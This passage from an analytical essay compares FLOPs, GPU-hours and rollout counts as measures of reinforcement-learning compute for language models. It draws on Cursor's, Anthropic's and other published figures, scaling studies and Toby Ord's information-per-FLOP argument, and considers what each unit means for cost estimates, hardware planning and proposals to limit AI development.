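| 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, as for Phi-4-reasoning | Tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.0% |
| 30% utilisation, as for Llama-Nemotron Ultra | GPU-hours | 2.1 × 10^23 | 12% |
| 5–20% utilisation, Denain and Wu's main text | GPU-hours | 0.36–1.4 × 10^23 | 2.0–7.9% |
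| 1–10% utilisation, Denain and Wu's appendix | GPU-hours | 0.07–0.71 × 10^23 | 0.4–4.0% |

The two token-based results differ by a quarter, while those based on GPU-hours span a factor of 30. With 30% utilisation, the FLOP ratio is 12%, the same as the GPU-hour ratio, because the rule gives reinforcement learning the same utilisation as pretraining. The 12% is therefore not an independent measurement of the arithmetic performed.

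Of the rules based on GPU-hours, only the appendix's has a range that includes the full count. That depends on the utilisation chosen for the example, but the choice is realistic. R1-Zero, Olmo 3's larger reasoning model and Beam had estimated average utilisation between 0.8% and 6%, which also fits the appendix's rule better than the main text's. Companies that publish less about their training may achieve higher utilisation.

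Denain and Wu's own calculation converts FLOPs to dollars, so assuming too high a utilisation underestimates a run's cost. In the example, reinforcement learning costs $400,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Estimating that cost from FLOPs gives $67,000 to $270,000 with the utilisation range in the main text, and $135,000 to $1.35 million with the range in the appendix.

### Composer 1.5 and the Claude models

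Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version of its coding model, starting from the same pretrained base, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor gave no unit for compute, and post-training can include work other than reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made up nearly all of the post-training compute, the previous version's reinforcement learning had used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, in whatever unit Cursor used.

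To match pretraining in FLOPs, Cursor would have needed to generate about 11 trillion tokens and train on each once, assuming the base model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. By comparison, Beam's 8,576 generating GPUs would have produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in four weeks at the speed of Reflection's serving test. If the rollouts contained as many tokens of tool output as generated text, 5.6 trillion generated tokens would be enough. Matching pretraining in GPU-hours would take a much smaller run, so that interpretation is easier to believe.

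On the other hand, Cursor may not have known how many GPU-hours the base model took. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi 2.5, an open model from another company, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Composer 1.5 also started from another company's model, Cursor could have calculated the pretraining FLOPs from published parameter and token counts, but it would not have known the GPU-hours unless the developer had disclosed them. This makes it more likely that Cursor compared FLOPs. It could still have estimated its own FLOPs from GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation, with the same risk of error as in the table above.

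Anthropic's figures for its Claude models do have a unit. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its pretraining results over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan and McCandlish also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the 2*N* and 6*N* rules, so they probably count operations the same way here.

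In a reply to backslashN, Nesov points out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest could have used more. He also calls the operations "FLOPs of undeterminate nature", because 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally despite their different speeds. Converting the limit into GPU-hours therefore requires guessing which kind Anthropic used.

A limit on operations also doesn't determine how GPU time is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose a model uses 9 × 10^25 FLOPs in pretraining at 40% utilisation and 1 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning at 3%. On H100s, pretraining takes about 63 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 94 million. Reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the operations but 60% of the GPU time. The EU AI Act's threshold for models that pose "systemic risks" is also set in operations, at 10^25, according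 to Epoch AI.

### The compute axis in scaling studies

Researchers who study how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute have not settled on a unit either. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200s. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and produced a training recipe called ScaleRL. The researchers fitted a curve to the model's success rate on test problems:

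$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start, *R*<sub>C</sub> is the rate after compute *C*, and *A* is the level at which the rate flattens out. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The largest run used an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, and its prediction closely matched the results up to 100,000.

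When progress is plotted against GPU-hours, better engineering looks like more efficient learning. The study attributes the faster learning with in-flight weight updates to less idle time, so part of this advantage would disappear if progress were plotted against FLOPs. GPU-hours are the better measure for an engineer choosing a system, but they don't isolate how much a model learns from a given amount of arithmetic, because they also depend on how busy the GPUs are.

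If utilisation stays constant during a run, switching from GPU-hours to FLOPs multiplies *C* and *C*<sub>mid</sub> by the same number and leaves *A* and *B* unchanged. But utilisation can drift, for example when rollouts grow longer and batches shrink. If FLOPs grow in proportion to *C*<sup>γ</sup>, the exponent on a FLOP axis is *B*/γ. With γ at 0.9, doubling GPU-hours gives 1.87 times the FLOPs, and *B* is 11% higher in FLOPs than in GPU-hours. Exponents are therefore hard to compare between runs whose utilisation changes differently.

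Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count rollouts instead. They define compute as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where *B*<sub>p</sub> is the number of problems per batch, *n* the number of rollouts per problem and *M* the number of updates. They chose rollouts over tokens because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate during training, so a budget in tokens gives little guidance in advance. When they repeated the analysis in tokens, they reached similar conclusions.

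The experiments took about 120,000 H200-hours on three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. With 32 easy problems per batch, 512 rollouts per problem remained the best choice at large budgets, in tests of up to 2,048.

Two runs that generate the same number of rollouts can take very different amounts of time. With 32 problems per batch, a model generates 163,840 rollouts in 10 updates with 512 rollouts per problem, or in 640 updates with 8 rollouts per problem. If rollouts are equally long, the FLOPs are also the same. But if the system is synchronous and the longest rollout in each batch takes ten minutes, generation takes at least 1.7 hours in the first run and 107 hours in the second. The gap is smaller if memory limits force the first run to split its much larger batches. A developer who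 pays for GPU time or has a deadline may therefore prefer more rollouts per problem than would be best under the study's budget, which is measured in rollouts.

Counting rollouts is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, because pretraining has no rollouts. The count also ignores length, although a 100,000-token rollout takes at least 100 times as many FLOPs as a 1,000-token one.

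### Information per FLOP

A model may learn much less from the same number of FLOPs in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Toby Ord argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), where he estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining.

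Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, identifying the next one takes only about 11 bits. A well-trained model can also predict much of the text from context, and he estimates the remaining information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

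In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole rollout gives at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome is predictable. At a success rate of 10%, for instance, the average is about 0.47 bits. One bit for a rollout of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. Agentic tasks can take a million output tokens, which raises the ratio to 3 million.

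Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining sometimes per GPU-hour and sometimes per FLOP, which give different results. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were right. Its base model's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens provided 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning provided about 20,000 to 50,000 times less information per FLOP than pretraining. It provided about 320,000 times less per GPU-hour, because its GPU utilisation was lower.

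Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that a reward with partial credit can carry more than one bit, although even 32 bits for a 10,000-token rollout would be nearly 1,000 times less per token than pretraining provides. He also notes that information varies in value, since whether a solution works nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment hardly matters at all.

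The number of bits is a poor measure of how much a training stage improves the skills it targets. R1-Zero improved greatly at competition mathematics, yet the 5.3 million bits would fit in less than 0.7 megabytes. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so reinforcement learning may mostly have had to make successful methods more frequent, which could take far less information than learning mathematics from scratch.

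Reinforcement learning can have a low information rate without necessarily running into sharply diminishing returns. If each improvement took 10,000 times as much compute as it would at pretraining's information rate, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The slope flattens only if the information per FLOP keeps falling, as it would if developers moved to ever longer tasks that still gave a single bit at the end.

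Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining gives a model its breadth. He expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. His hypothesis is about what models learn, so counting FLOPs or bits cannot settle it.

### Which unit for which purpose

GPU-hours are the right unit for cost, because converting them to dollars takes only a rental price, while converting FLOPs takes the full formula from Denain and Wu and an assumed utilisation. The rental price must match the chip, because an hour on a GB200 costs more and provides more computation than an hour on an H100. The cost of the final run, even if correct, excludes most of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in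 2024, and for 23% and 12% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year.

Hardware planning also requires separate GPU-hour figures for generation and training, and the length of the longest rollouts. A total in FLOPs can mislead a planner. In the invented run above, matching pretraining's FLOPs in reinforcement learning would take about 15 million GPU-hours at the same utilisation. A company that budgeted for the 1.7 million that pretraining took would have about a ninth of what it needed.

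FLOPs are the better unit for measuring the amount of training, but generation should be counted separately because only updates change the weights. In the invented run, updates alone use 1.0% as many FLOPs as pretraining, and the whole reinforcement-learning stage uses 1.3%.

The choice of measure also affects proposals to limit or monitor AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A limit on total FLOPs would count that stage, but for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model the stage would have added only about half a percent to pretraining FLOPs, compared with 9% to pretraining GPU-hours.

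Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their workloads in GPU-hours. Their sample log also records the type of chip, which auditors need to add up hours from different hardware. GPU-hours suit this purpose because a log can record them directly, whereas counting FLOPs requires knowing each model's size and how many tokens it processed. GPU-hours would also include the time chips sit idle during reinforcement learning, and so reflect its full share of a company's hardware.
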